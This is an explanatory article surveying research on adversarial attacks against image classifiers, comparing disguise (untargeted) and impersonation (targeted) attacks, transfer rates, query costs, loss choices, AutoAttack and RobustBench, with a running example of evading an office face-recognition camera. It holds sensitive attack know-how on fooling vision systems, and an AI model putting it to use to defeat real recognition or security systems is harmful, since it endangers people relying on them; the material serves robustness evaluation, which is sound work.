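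*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to study on ImageNet whether images altered to fool one network also fool others. The researchers took 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly, attacked one network at a time, and tested the altered images on the other four. They allowed large changes, with a root mean square of about 23 on the 255-step scale. Between 61 and 95 percent of the disguises also fooled another network, depending on the pair. For impersonation, they chose targets unlike the true class and found that the altered images "almost never transfer with their target labels".

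Their study of the networks' geometry suggests why. The borders between classes lay in similar places on different networks, so a change that crossed a border on one was likely to cross it on another. But the directions that changed the scores fastest were nearly perpendicular between networks. A perturbation tuned to raise Paul's score on the substitute may therefore do little to raise it on the real camera. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) cites several other researchers who trace failed transfer to mismatched internal geometry, such as fragile features that two networks don't share.

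A disguise can also succeed just by damaging the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that a large perturbation can spoil an image's content so badly that many networks misclassify it, even if they share no particular weakness. An attacker can't rely on such damage to produce a chosen label. If the damaged images were spread evenly over ImageNet's 999 wrong classes, only about 0.1 percent would get the target label.

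Liu and colleagues addressed this by attacking several substitutes at once, so that the perturbation couldn't depend on the peculiarities of one. For the first time, a large share of impersonations transferred. Some altered images fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service, although the attackers didn't know its training data, network or list of labels.

### Transfer rates in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared disguise and impersonation under the same conditions. They attacked a ResNet-50 with 500 ImageNet photographs, ran every attack for ten steps, and tested the altered photographs on three networks with newer designs. The percentages are averages over those three networks, and the limit is the largest change allowed to any value.

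| Attack | Disguise, limit 16/255 | Impersonation, limit 16/255 | Disguise, limit 4/255 | Impersonation, limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 0.6% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 1.6% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 0.3% |

Three other attacks impersonated the target less than 1 percent of the time at either limit. OPS, the most successful attack, combines information from many randomly transformed versions of the image at each step. Its 11.7 percent success rate is more than a hundred times the rate expected from random labels, so it does transfer some information about the target to other networks.

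PGD and OPS had difficulty with transfer, since both impersonated the target at least 99 percent of the time on the ResNet-50 itself at the larger limit. BFA did so on only 27 percent of images. Ten steps were evidently too few for BFA, so its 0.6 percent reflects an unfinished search as well as poor transfer.

In a February 2026 benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues again attacked a ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255, but allowed 300 steps for impersonation and ten for disguise. Their published averages include the ResNet-50 itself and five defended systems, so the following table averages their results over only the seven other undefended networks.

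| Attack | Disguise, 10 steps | Impersonation, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 96% | 24% |
| L2T | 85% | 78% |
| BSR | 84% | 27% |
| DeCoWA | 82% | 26% |
| STM | 79% | 15% |

L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine at each step, succeeded at impersonation nearly as often as at disguise. On one network, Visformer, it succeeded more often at impersonation (93.6 percent) than at disguise (88.0 percent). Any successful impersonation is also a disguise, so this must be because impersonation had 30 times as many steps. L2T also did better at impersonation than Everywhere, an attack designed specifically for it, which averaged 54 percent on the same seven networks. OPS was the best attack at disguise but the second worst at impersonation, so success at disguise is a poor guide to success at impersonation.

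Defences widened the gap again. L2T's impersonation rate was below 3 percent on four of the five defended systems, while its disguise rates on those four were 40 to 80 percent. The benchmark inflates those disguise rates by counting every wrong label as a success, including mistakes the system would make without an attack. On the adversarially trained network, a basic attack that transfers badly to the undefended networks had a disguise rate of 39.7 percent, and L2T reached only 48.6 percent. Most of these disguises were probably ordinary errors. Such errors add almost nothing to impersonation rates, because they rarely produce the label the attacker chose.

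In these benchmarks, the attacker's substitute is trained on the same classes as the real system. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, removed part of that advantage. They trained a program on 200 ImageNet classes to make a photograph resemble any example image in a network's internal features, then used it to impersonate the other 800. With VGG-19 as the substitute, the success rate on eight other networks ranged from 4 to 41 percent. When the real system used a different list of labels, the rate was 6 to 13 percent for bird species and 5 to 19 percent for car models. On CIFAR-10 it was 9 to 13 percent, hardly better than chance with ten classes.

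An attack with high success on the substitute network may not transfer to other networks. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), an attack impersonated the chosen class in 85.5 percent of images on the network it was built against, but in at most 1.4 percent on each of five other undefended ImageNet networks.

### The cost in queries

An attacker who can send images to the real system doesn't have to rely on transfer. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) tested such an attack for both disguise and impersonation. The attack draws small rectangles meant to cover about 1 or 2 percent of an ImageNet photograph and reads the probabilities the network returns. It keeps the rectangles that lower the true class's probability or, for impersonation, raise the probability of a randomly chosen target class. Later it stops adding rectangles and tries moving the ones it has. The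 table gives results for 2 percent coverage and a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Network | Disguise: success | Disguise: average queries | Impersonation: success | Impersonation: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 796 | 43.0% | 7,544 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 176 | 80.0% | 4,417 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2% | 1,131 | 70.8% | 5,684 |

Impersonation took 5 to 25 times as many queries as disguise on average. The real difference is larger, because each failure counts as only 10,000 queries, even if it would have needed many more. On VGG-16, a successful impersonation took about 3,000 queries, compared with 176 for a successful disguise. The best attack on ResNet-50 was an older one called IMPACT, which impersonated the target on 57.8 percent of images.

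The gap between disguise and impersonation success rates depends on the query limit. Halving the limit to 5,000 queries lowered STROKE's disguise rate on ResNet-50 only from 98.4 to 96.8 percent, but cut its impersonation rate from 43.0 to 27.2 percent. Impersonation was still improving when the queries ran out, so a higher limit would narrow the gap in success rates, but not the gap in the number of queries needed.

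If the system returns only a label, the attacker can't use the score for Paul to tell whether a change is helping. Most attacks therefore start with an image that already gets the label the attacker wants and gradually bring it closer to the original. An image with any wrong label will do for a disguise, but for impersonation the attacker first has to find one that the system labels as the target.

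Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how hard impersonation is using 5,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets, each paired with a random target class. They used another image to decide whether each pixel value should go up or down, then moved all the values by the same, gradually increasing amount and checked whether the label ever became the target.

| Dataset | Classes | Directions from an unrelated image that reach the target | Directions from an image of the target class |
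|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

With an unrelated image, the chance of reaching the target falls about 40-fold between 10 and 1,000 classes. If all wrong classes were equally likely, it would fall 111-fold, from 1/9 to 1/999. The drop may be smaller because a single path can pass through several classes' regions. The datasets and networks also differ in other ways, so the number of classes may not explain the whole drop.

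Starting from an image of the target helps most when there are many classes. On ImageNet it makes success about 20 times as likely. Nine in ten of these directions still fail, because they keep only the direction of each pixel's change and not its size. GuidedRay therefore generates many varied directions from one or more pictures of the target, tests each with a single query, and starts the slower process of shrinking the perturbation only when one succeeds. In Ines's case, a few different photographs of Paul would help more than many copies of the same one.

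Training in advance can remove most of the queries an impersonation attack needs. The attack in *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, for this purpose. On ImageNet it impersonated the target on more than 93 percent of images for every convolutional network tested, and on one of them, DenseNet-169, it needed an average of only 2.12 queries. Two earlier query attacks succeeded on less than 13 percent of images and used hundreds of queries. The 2.12 figure leaves out the computation needed to train the generator, which an attacker can spread over many images but would find hard to justify for one.

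## Choosing the loss: why disguise is often best sought through a target class

Impersonation is harder than disguise, but one of the best ways to find a disguise is to aim for a particular wrong class. If Ines wants the camera to identify her as anyone else, she may do better by trying to look like Olga than by trying to look less like herself.

An attacker chooses the aim and the loss separately. The aim determines which labels count as success, and the loss is the number that guides the search. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) writes the aim as a set of accepted labels and the loss as a separate function. An attacker can therefore accept any of 999 labels and still steer the search towards one of them.

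### Where the freed probability goes

The traditional loss for disguise is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the true class's probability. The attacker tries to raise this loss, which is the same as lowering p_y. Some attacks, including the rectangle attack by Gupta and colleagues, lower p_y directly.

With two classes, any probability the true class loses goes to the only other class. With K classes, lowering the true class's probability p_y guarantees a disguise only once p_y falls below 1/K, the average probability of a class. This threshold is 10 percent for ten classes but 0.1 percent for 1,000. Above it, the true class can still have the highest probability if the other classes share the rest evenly enough.

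Suppose the office camera gives Ines a probability of 0.60. One pair of glasses lowers this to 0.30 but spreads the freed probability over the other 999 employees, none of whom gets more than 0.05. Another pair lowers it only to 0.45 but raises Olga to 0.46. Only the second pair disguises Ines, but a search that minimizes only p_y will choose the first.

The same thing happens at each step of a white-box search. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compare the directions in which different losses push an image. Write ∇z_j for the direction that raises class j's score fastest. Cross-entropy pushes the image along

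−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇z_j

so it pushes the true class's score down and every wrong class's score up, each in proportion to its probability. If Ines has 0.60 and Olga, her strongest rival, has 0.04, Olga gets only a tenth of the upward push. The other 998 employees share the rest, and their directions may conflict with hers.

The margin loss, which is the disguise margin defined earlier, pushes along ∇z_m − ∇z_y, where m is the strongest rival at that moment, so all the upward push goes to one class. The two losses push in the same direction when there are only two classes, and in nearly the same direction when one rival already has most of the remaining probability. The waste therefore depends on how widely that probability is spread among the rivals, and the number of classes K only limits how widely it can be spread.

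Cross-entropy can fail with only three classes. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) gives a linear example, repeated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), in which the attacker can move a point by at most 0.8. The following scores reproduce its result: Ines always scores 1, Paul scores u + v, and Olga scores v − u. The search starts at u = 0, v = 0.

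| Loss | Best point (u, v) | Ines | Paul | Olga | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | Ines |
| Margin | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Paul |

Maximizing cross-entropy lowers Ines's probability to 0.38, the lowest that any allowed point gives. But it does so by raising Paul's and Olga's probabilities equally, and neither overtakes her. The margin loss leaves her with slightly more probability but disguises her, because someone else's probability is higher than hers.

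### Committing to one rival

Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, measured this waste in black-box attacks on ImageNet networks. They call it class drift, because the altered image moves towards one wrong class and then another without reaching any. One attack they tested, Square Attack, changes random square patches and normally uses the margin loss. On a ResNet-50, with up to 15,000 iterations, it succeeded on 98.7 percent of images with the margin loss but only 85.0 percent with cross-entropy.

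Their remedy is to run the ordinary attack briefly, find the most probable wrong class, and raise that class's probability for the rest of the search. Any wrong label still counts as success. This brought Square Attack with cross-entropy back up to 98.0 percent, but made no difference to the version that already used the margin loss.

They also tested SimBA, which tries one small change at a time and keeps it if p_y falls. The next table gives success rates on the ResNet-50 with a limit of 10,000 iterations.

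| Class the search steers towards | SimBA | Square Attack with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 81% |
| The leading wrong class, fixed early | 70% | 94% |
| The class that the ordinary attack ended in | 70% | 95% |
| A random wrong class | 14% | 53% |

The last row shows that committing to a target class doesn't help by itself. A random class out of 999 is usually far away, and steering towards it is much worse than having no target. But the leading class doesn't have to be the one the ordinary attack would have ended in, since the two often differed and the success rates were still almost the same.

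The attacker hardly needs to explore before choosing a target class. Switching to a target after 5 iterations worked as well as switching after 500. With SimBA, targeting the runner-up class on the unaltered photograph succeeded 79 percent of the time, against 80 percent with exploration. Square Attack's patches disturb the class ranking more, and five iterations of exploration raised its success rate from 96 to 99 percent.

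The gains were largest on networks that were hard for the ordinary attack. SimBA improved by 27 percentage points on the ResNet-50 and 6 on a vision transformer, but by only 1 to 5 on three easier networks. A third attack, Bandits, which estimates the gradient from its queries, gained nothing from a fixed target, and on one network its success rate fell from 49 to 41 percent.

An attacker who sees all the probabilities can compute the margin loss, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two scores. Tariolle and Yger therefore seem too pessimistic about the margin loss when they argue that their method is still useful because an attacker may see probabilities but not scores, and so can't use that loss. SimBA and the attack by Gupta and colleagues could both use it. The attack by Gupta and colleagues already rarely fails at disguise, so it would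 mostly just need fewer queries.

### Defended networks and smaller numbers of classes

On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, fixing a target class made no significant difference. Tariolle and Yger attribute this to how hard the images were to disguise. For about 40 of the 50 images on the defended ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or had still failed when it ended. Only 9 or 10 images fell between these extremes, where a more direct search could turn a failure into a success.

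All their experiments used 1,000 classes. They expect a smaller benefit with fewer classes, because the probability has fewer classes to spread across, but they didn't test this.

Xie and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from white-box attacks on 29 adversarially trained networks. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss in PGD lowered accuracy under attack by an average of 2.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on ImageNet, so the advantage didn't grow steadily with the number of classes. One of the eleven ImageNet networks accounts for most of the ImageNet average, which is 0.4 without it. The perturbation limit was also half as large on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of K, but it agrees with Tariolle and Yger's result for defended networks.

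Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe another weakness of cross-entropy, which matters even with ten classes. When p_y is very close to 1, every weight in the cross-entropy direction is close to 0. The computer may then round the whole gradient to zero, leaving the search with no direction. On one CIFAR-10 defence, an attack using cross-entropy left 79.67 percent accuracy, while one using a targeted loss left 41.16 percent. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which does not change any label, made the cross-entropy attack far more effective.

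*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, but worse than cross-entropy on some networks. Switching between the two during one search lowered the networks' accuracy under attack by about another percentage point.

Xie and colleagues combine them differently, by maximising p_m − p_y, the difference between the two probabilities instead of the two scores. The gradient of this difference is a weighted sum of the gradients of two cross-entropy losses, one that lowers p_y and one that raises p_m. It lowered the remaining accuracy by 0.3 points more than the ordinary margin loss on CIFAR-10, 0.5 more on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 more on ImageNet. With many classes, then, it seems useful for the loss to depend partly on the other rival classes.

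### Running a search for every target

The margin loss targets whichever rival class currently scores highest, and that can be the wrong one. Suppose Ines can tint her glasses anywhere between red and blue. A redder tint raises Paul's score, but never quite to hers, while a blue enough tint puts Olga's score above hers. If the search starts on the red side, where Paul is the strongest rival, it moves to the reddest tint and stops there without disguising her.

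This is the toy example in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. With two random starting points, a search using the margin loss succeeds 75 percent of the time. Two separate searches, one for Paul and one for Olga, always succeed. The paper calls this method MultiTargeted but describes it as an "untargeted attack with an alternative surrogate loss". The method raises z_t − z_y for each wrong class t in turn and keeps any altered image that the network misclassifies, whatever the label.

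For linear classifiers, the paper proves that MultiTargeted always finds the best perturbation in K − 1 searches, provided the set of allowed perturbations is convex. Each difference z_t − z_y is linear, so a search that keeps increasing it reaches its maximum over that set. The margin loss is the maximum of several such functions and can have several local maxima. In a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers, the margin search with two starts found 96.16 percent of the disguises that existed. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, it found 92.39 percent. The margin search therefore does worst on classifiers that are hard to fool, since they have few reachable wrong classes.

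The guarantee doesn't carry over to deep networks, which aren't linear, but adversarial training tends to make a network nearly linear around each image. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 61.10 percent under an ordinary search with the margin loss and 56.30 percent under MultiTargeted.

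MultiTargeted took nine times as many steps as the ordinary attack in that comparison, because it ran 20 searches of 200 steps for each of nine classes, while the ordinary attack ran 20 in all. The extra steps don't seem to explain the gap. Uesato and colleagues also ran the ordinary attack with 1,000 searches of 100 steps, nearly three times MultiTargeted's total, and it did slightly worse than with 20 searches of 200. Repeating the search from new starting points doesn't help much if nearly all of them lead to the same wrong class.

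MultiTargeted's advantage can be smaller when both attacks use equal computation. On two other CIFAR-10 networks, it reduced accuracy to 44.05 and 53.07 percent, compared with 44.51 and 53.70 percent for the ordinary search. On an MNIST network it did slightly worse than the ordinary search, leaving accuracy at 88.43 percent instead of 88.21. That network is far from linear around its images, so trying many starting points helps more than trying many targets.

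The choice of search can also change which defence looks better. The MultiTargeted paper tested three ImageNet networks, including a standard ResNet-152 and a version with extra layers meant to remove adversarial noise. The modified network seemed more robust under the ordinary attack, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

### AutoAttack and its nine classes

Running a separate search for each target is practical with ten classes, but with 1,000 classes and 100 steps per target, it takes 99,900 steps per image. The MultiTargeted paper therefore suggests trying only the wrong classes with the highest scores. On its three ImageNet networks, trying just two targets was enough to beat the ordinary attack with the same amount of computation.

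Croce and Hein made a similar choice in AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness. It combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any succeeds. Two of the four run a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unaltered image. One is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the other, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

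The limit of nine targets is there to reduce computation. Untargeted FAB has to work out at every step how each class's score responds to every pixel, so the time and memory it needs grow in proportion to K. Croce and Hein found this prohibitive for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Targeted FAB considers only the border between y and t, so with nine targets the time and memory it needs no longer depend on K.

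Using targets also made the attacks stronger. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted PGD left lower accuracy than untargeted PGD in 35 of 36 comparisons, by as much as 12 percentage points. The untargeted version used a little over half as much computation, because it ran from five random starts while the targeted version tried nine targets. MNIST was again the exception, and the targeted version did worse on six of nine networks there.

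Nine targets cover every wrong class when there are ten classes, but fewer than 1 percent of them when there are 1,000. An attacker may then be able to disguise an image only as a class outside those nine, and the image would be wrongly counted as robust. As the formula for linear classifiers showed, the nearest class can have a low score.

AutoAttack is partly protected against this because its other two attacks, PGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack, can end in any class. Results from Xie and colleagues also suggest that it misses little. They combined a nine-target search with their own attack, which can follow any rival class. On eleven ImageNet networks, this lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.09 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, in a quarter of the time. But nobody in these studies tried all 999 targets, so the number of missed disguises is unknown.

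Trying nine likely classes is probably still better than trying many random ones. Carlini and Wagner tried 100 random targets for each ImageNet image, which gave them only a 10 percent chance of including the easiest target.

### Succeeding without reaching the target

The targeted loss in MultiTargeted, z_t − z_y, compares only the target class with the true class. If it is positive, the target scores higher than the true class, so the disguise succeeds. A third class may still score highest, however. With glasses A in the earlier example, Paul scored 4.5, Ines 2 and Olga 5. A search aimed at Paul would have reached a difference of 2.5 and disguised Ines, but the classifier would have identified her as Olga.

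AutoAttack's targeted loss has the same property. It is

(z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4)) / 2)

where z_(1), z_(3) and z_(4) are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The denominator cancels any rescaling of the scores, which protects the search from the rounding problem described above. The numerator still compares only t and y. For glasses A the loss is 2.5 / 3.5, or about 0.71, even though Paul hasn't won.

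This matters only for an impersonation, which has to beat every other class. *You Only Query Once* (2021) nevertheless uses z_t − z_y for impersonation. If the attacker doesn't know the true label, the paper suggests replacing y with the strongest class other than t. If the search updates that class at each step, the new difference is exactly the impersonation margin, so it suits impersonation better than z_t − z_y.

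Another common choice is the target's log-probability, log p_t. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) uses the margin loss for disguise but switches to log p_t for impersonation, so that the target gains on all other classes. Cross-entropy works much better when used this way. Its gradient raises only the target's logit and lowers mainly those of the most probable rivals. The gradient also doesn't vanish when p_y, the probability of the true class, is almost 1, and its direction is then almost exactly ∇z_t − ∇z_y.

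### Are targeted attacks stronger?

Papers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" and leave them out of their experiments. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, write that targeted attacks are much weaker. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, ran experiments to settle the conflict and sided with Kurakin and colleagues.

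Most of the conflict disappears once we ask what counted as success and how the attacker chose the target.

| Source | Success for the untargeted attack | Success for the targeted attack | Targets | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (an argument about search) | any wrong label | any wrong label | every class, keeping the closest result | targeted |
| Uesato and colleagues | any wrong label | any wrong label | every class | targeted |
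| Kurakin and colleagues | any wrong label | the chosen label | one per image | untargeted |
| Lindqvist | any wrong label | any wrong label | one random class | untargeted |

Carlini and Wagner's argument, mentioned earlier, is about search methods, and the results of Uesato and colleagues support it.

Kurakin and colleagues compared disguise and impersonation as aims in a 2017 competition, where teams submitted programs to fool ImageNet classifiers they couldn't see or query. An untargeted entry scored a point for any wrong label, and a targeted entry only for the label the organisers had chosen. The same team won both contests, with 78 percent of the possible points for disguise and 40 percent for impersonation. Every targeted entry failed every time against at least one defence. These results reflect the difficulty of transferring an impersonation, which has no bearing on how best to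 search for a disguise.

Lindqvist counted any wrong label as a success for both kinds of attack, so the experiment does compare search methods, but each targeted search had only one random target. PGD cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier from 84.3 percent to 10.9 percent without a target and to 44.9 percent with one. This fits Tariolle and Yger's finding that a random class is a poor target.

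The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack are harder to believe. The targeted version left accuracy at 84.0 percent. Every image that reached its target would have counted as an error, so the attack must have failed almost every time. Yet Carlini and Wagner had reached every target on their own undefended CIFAR-10 network. A fault in the set-up seems a more likely explanation than a weakness of targeted attacks.

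## Which wrong class a disguise reaches, and whether it matters

A disguise can make a classifier choose any wrong class, but some are far more likely than others. On ImageNet, the classifier usually chooses a class that already scored highly on the unaltered image, and often one that a person might also confuse with the true class. Researchers disagree about whether confusing such similar classes should count as a successful attack, and their answer affects how they test defences.

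### Near neighbours

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) report the most detailed measurement in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, altered them to fool one network, and recorded the labels that other networks gave them. In 71 percent of the 289,244 successful transfers, the wrong label was among the top five for the unaltered photograph. Because the true label held first place, only four of the 999 wrong classes could meet this condition, so the figure would be 0.4 percent if every wrong class were equally likely. The second- and third-ranked classes accounted for 60 percent, which fits the earlier point that the effective number of rivals can be far below K − 1.

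The wrong classes were also similar in meaning to the correct ones. ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy taken from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, so Ozbulak and colleagues could count how often an image of one kind of bird was misclassified as another kind. The last column of the next table gives the rate expected if all wrong classes were equally likely.

| Group | Classes in the group | Wrong label from the same group | Expected by chance |
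|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Arachnids | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% |

Canines have the highest rate partly because ImageNet has so many of them. Compared with chance, the effect is stronger in the small groups. A canine became another canine about 7 times as often as expected by chance, and an arachnid became another arachnid about 65 times as often. The pattern held for every network and both attacks, though it was weaker for man-made objects than for living things.

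Ozbulak and colleagues allowed changes of up to 38/255 to each pixel value so that enough disguises would transfer between models. This is more than twice the usual limit in transfer experiments. The smallest change that disguises an image moves it into the nearest region that the classifier assigns to a wrong class, and that class needn't be similar in meaning to the right one.

Attacks with visible changes can produce both near and distant errors. Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, altered ImageNet photographs with straight black lines that anyone could draw with a marker pen. Untargeted attacks using up to nine lines changed the label of 81.8 percent of images. In the published examples, a cockatoo was mislabelled as an albatross and a tree frog as a chameleon, but a volcano was mislabelled as a sundial.

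### One perturbation for every image

The pattern changes when the attacker has to use the same perturbation on every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such perturbations by going through 10,000 photographs. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change the classifier's label for a photograph, their algorithm added the smallest further change that would do so, then kept the total within a fixed size limit.

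A single perturbation that altered no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255 changed the labels of 78 to 94 percent of new photographs, depending on the network. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30 percent of labels.

The researchers then drew a map of GoogLeNet's errors, with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its altered images received. The map had separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster led to a single label. GoogLeNet therefore gave the same few labels to altered images from many different classes, although the algorithm did not aim for any particular label.

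Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the image space, but they didn't measure the regions. Large regions would be easy to reach from many starting points, as the earlier bounds suggest. The perturbation might instead contain a pattern that the network associates with the dominant label, whatever the underlying image.

In the office, a universal disguise would be a sticker that anyone could wear. If the system identified most wearers as Olga, the guards would soon notice that she seemed to arrive dozens of times a day. An attack fitted to each wearer would be harder to spot, because the system would usually misidentify the wearer as a colleague who already looked similar.

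### Does one terrier taken for another count?

ImageNet has so many dog breeds that an attacker can often succeed at disguise by getting one terrier classified as another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends judging ImageNet networks by their accuracy under targeted attacks instead. The reason, given in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), is that confusing two very similar breeds isn't a meaningful failure. A random target is usually a very different class, so reaching it shows that the attacker has real control.

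Ozbulak and colleagues have similar doubts. They say many of the errors they counted are plausible misclassifications rather than adversarial successes, and ask whether confusing two brown dogs should count as much as misreading a road sign.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) take the opposing view in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They agree that an attack is stronger if it can reach a chosen target. But a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks. In their view, the advice to use targets was meant for people demonstrating attacks, not for those showing that a defence is secure. Athalye is an author of both papers, so this is as much a clarification as a dispute.

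The argument follows from the earlier rule that every successful impersonation is also a disguise, but not the reverse. Suppose an attacker can move every image into exactly 4 of the 999 wrong classes. A test with one random target per image would show impersonation failing on about 99.6 percent of images, although the attacker can disguise all of them.

Random targets are also a poor substitute for harmful ones. Two classes can look alike but have very different consequences, such as a harmless mole and a melanoma. In the office, the colleague who most resembles Ines may be the one with a key to the laboratory. A random target would rarely be that colleague, so the test would usually miss the easiest harmful error.

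A better test for the terrier would use the earlier condition for sets of acceptable labels and count the attack as successful if the photograph gets any of the 870 labels outside the canine group. This would exclude confusions between breeds without limiting the attacker to one arbitrary target. The experiment by Ozbulak and colleagues doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. About 15 percent of the successful transfers from canine images got a label outside the group, but an attacker trying to leave the group would probably do better.

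### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues followed the advice about targets when they tested their own defence, adversarial logit pairing. It trains the network on both an original image and an altered version, and penalises differences between the network's scores for the two. On ImageNet, they used targeted attacks in both training and testing, with either random classes or the least likely class for the image as targets.

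In white-box tests with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and attacks of at most ten steps, the defended network still classified 27.9 percent of images correctly, compared with 1.5 percent for the best earlier defence and 3.9 percent for the team's own version of ordinary adversarial training. These figures may overstate the network's robustness, because attacks with more steps could fool it more often.

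Engstrom and colleagues tested a network that the team had released. The default attack in the accompanying code took 20 steps, and increasing this to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps.

| Test at a limit of 16/255 | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Targeted, as published by Kannan and colleagues | 27.9% |
| Targeted, by Engstrom and colleagues | 0.6% |
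| Untargeted, by Engstrom and colleagues | 0.1% |

In the targeted test, the model classified 98.6 percent of images as their randomly chosen target class. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they hadn't released.

The defence failed against both disguise and impersonation, so it isn't an example of a network that resists only impersonation. The earlier test more likely missed the weakness because its search stopped too early, since the longer attack also used random targets and succeeded. Using random targets may still have helped to hide the weakness. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, a weak search could disguise every image but almost never reach a chosen target, so a short test with random targets can make a defence look much better than it is.

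Engstrom and colleagues also criticise the use of targets in training. Standard adversarial training looks for the altered image on which the network does worst. Training with a random target instead looks for the altered image that the network scores highest as that target, which may be much less damaging.

### The current leaderboard

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard today, tests disguise attacks. Its home page describes the attack on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard as untargeted, and its ImageNet scores come from the same AutoAttack procedure. AutoAttack counts any wrong label as a success, so a defence fails even when the classifier mistakes one breed of terrier for another.

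In *RobustBench*'s ImageNet table, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank networks by their accuracy when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The best is Swin-L, a large vision transformer trained with a method called MIMIR. It classifies 59.68 percent of images correctly under attack and 78.62 percent without one. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.52 percent without an attack and zero under attack.

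The highest published score appears to be 71.0 percent, from a network that isn't in the table. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained this billion-parameter network on more than a billion images from the web. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finished with full-size images and a three-step attack. They tested the network with AutoAttack at the same limit of 4/255.

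These scores can't be compared directly with the 27.9 percent once claimed for logit pairing, because that test allowed changes four times as large. Small differences between today's scores may not mean much either, since the second-best network in the table, another Swin-L, scores 59.56 percent there but 62.3 percent on a different sample of 1,000 images.

Making a network robust to attack still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same or the closest available design. On such images, the robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate.

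### Whether robust networks make human errors

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four robust ImageNet networks, including the 59.56 percent Swin-L, group images as people do. If the strongest networks did, their remaining errors might mostly be understandable. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two networks disagreed. One might favour "lion", for example, and the other "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

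Each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other participants matched a participant's choice about 86 percent of the time. The networks had to average about 50 percent, because each choice a person made agreed with exactly one of the two networks. The lack of a clear winner among the four is more informative.

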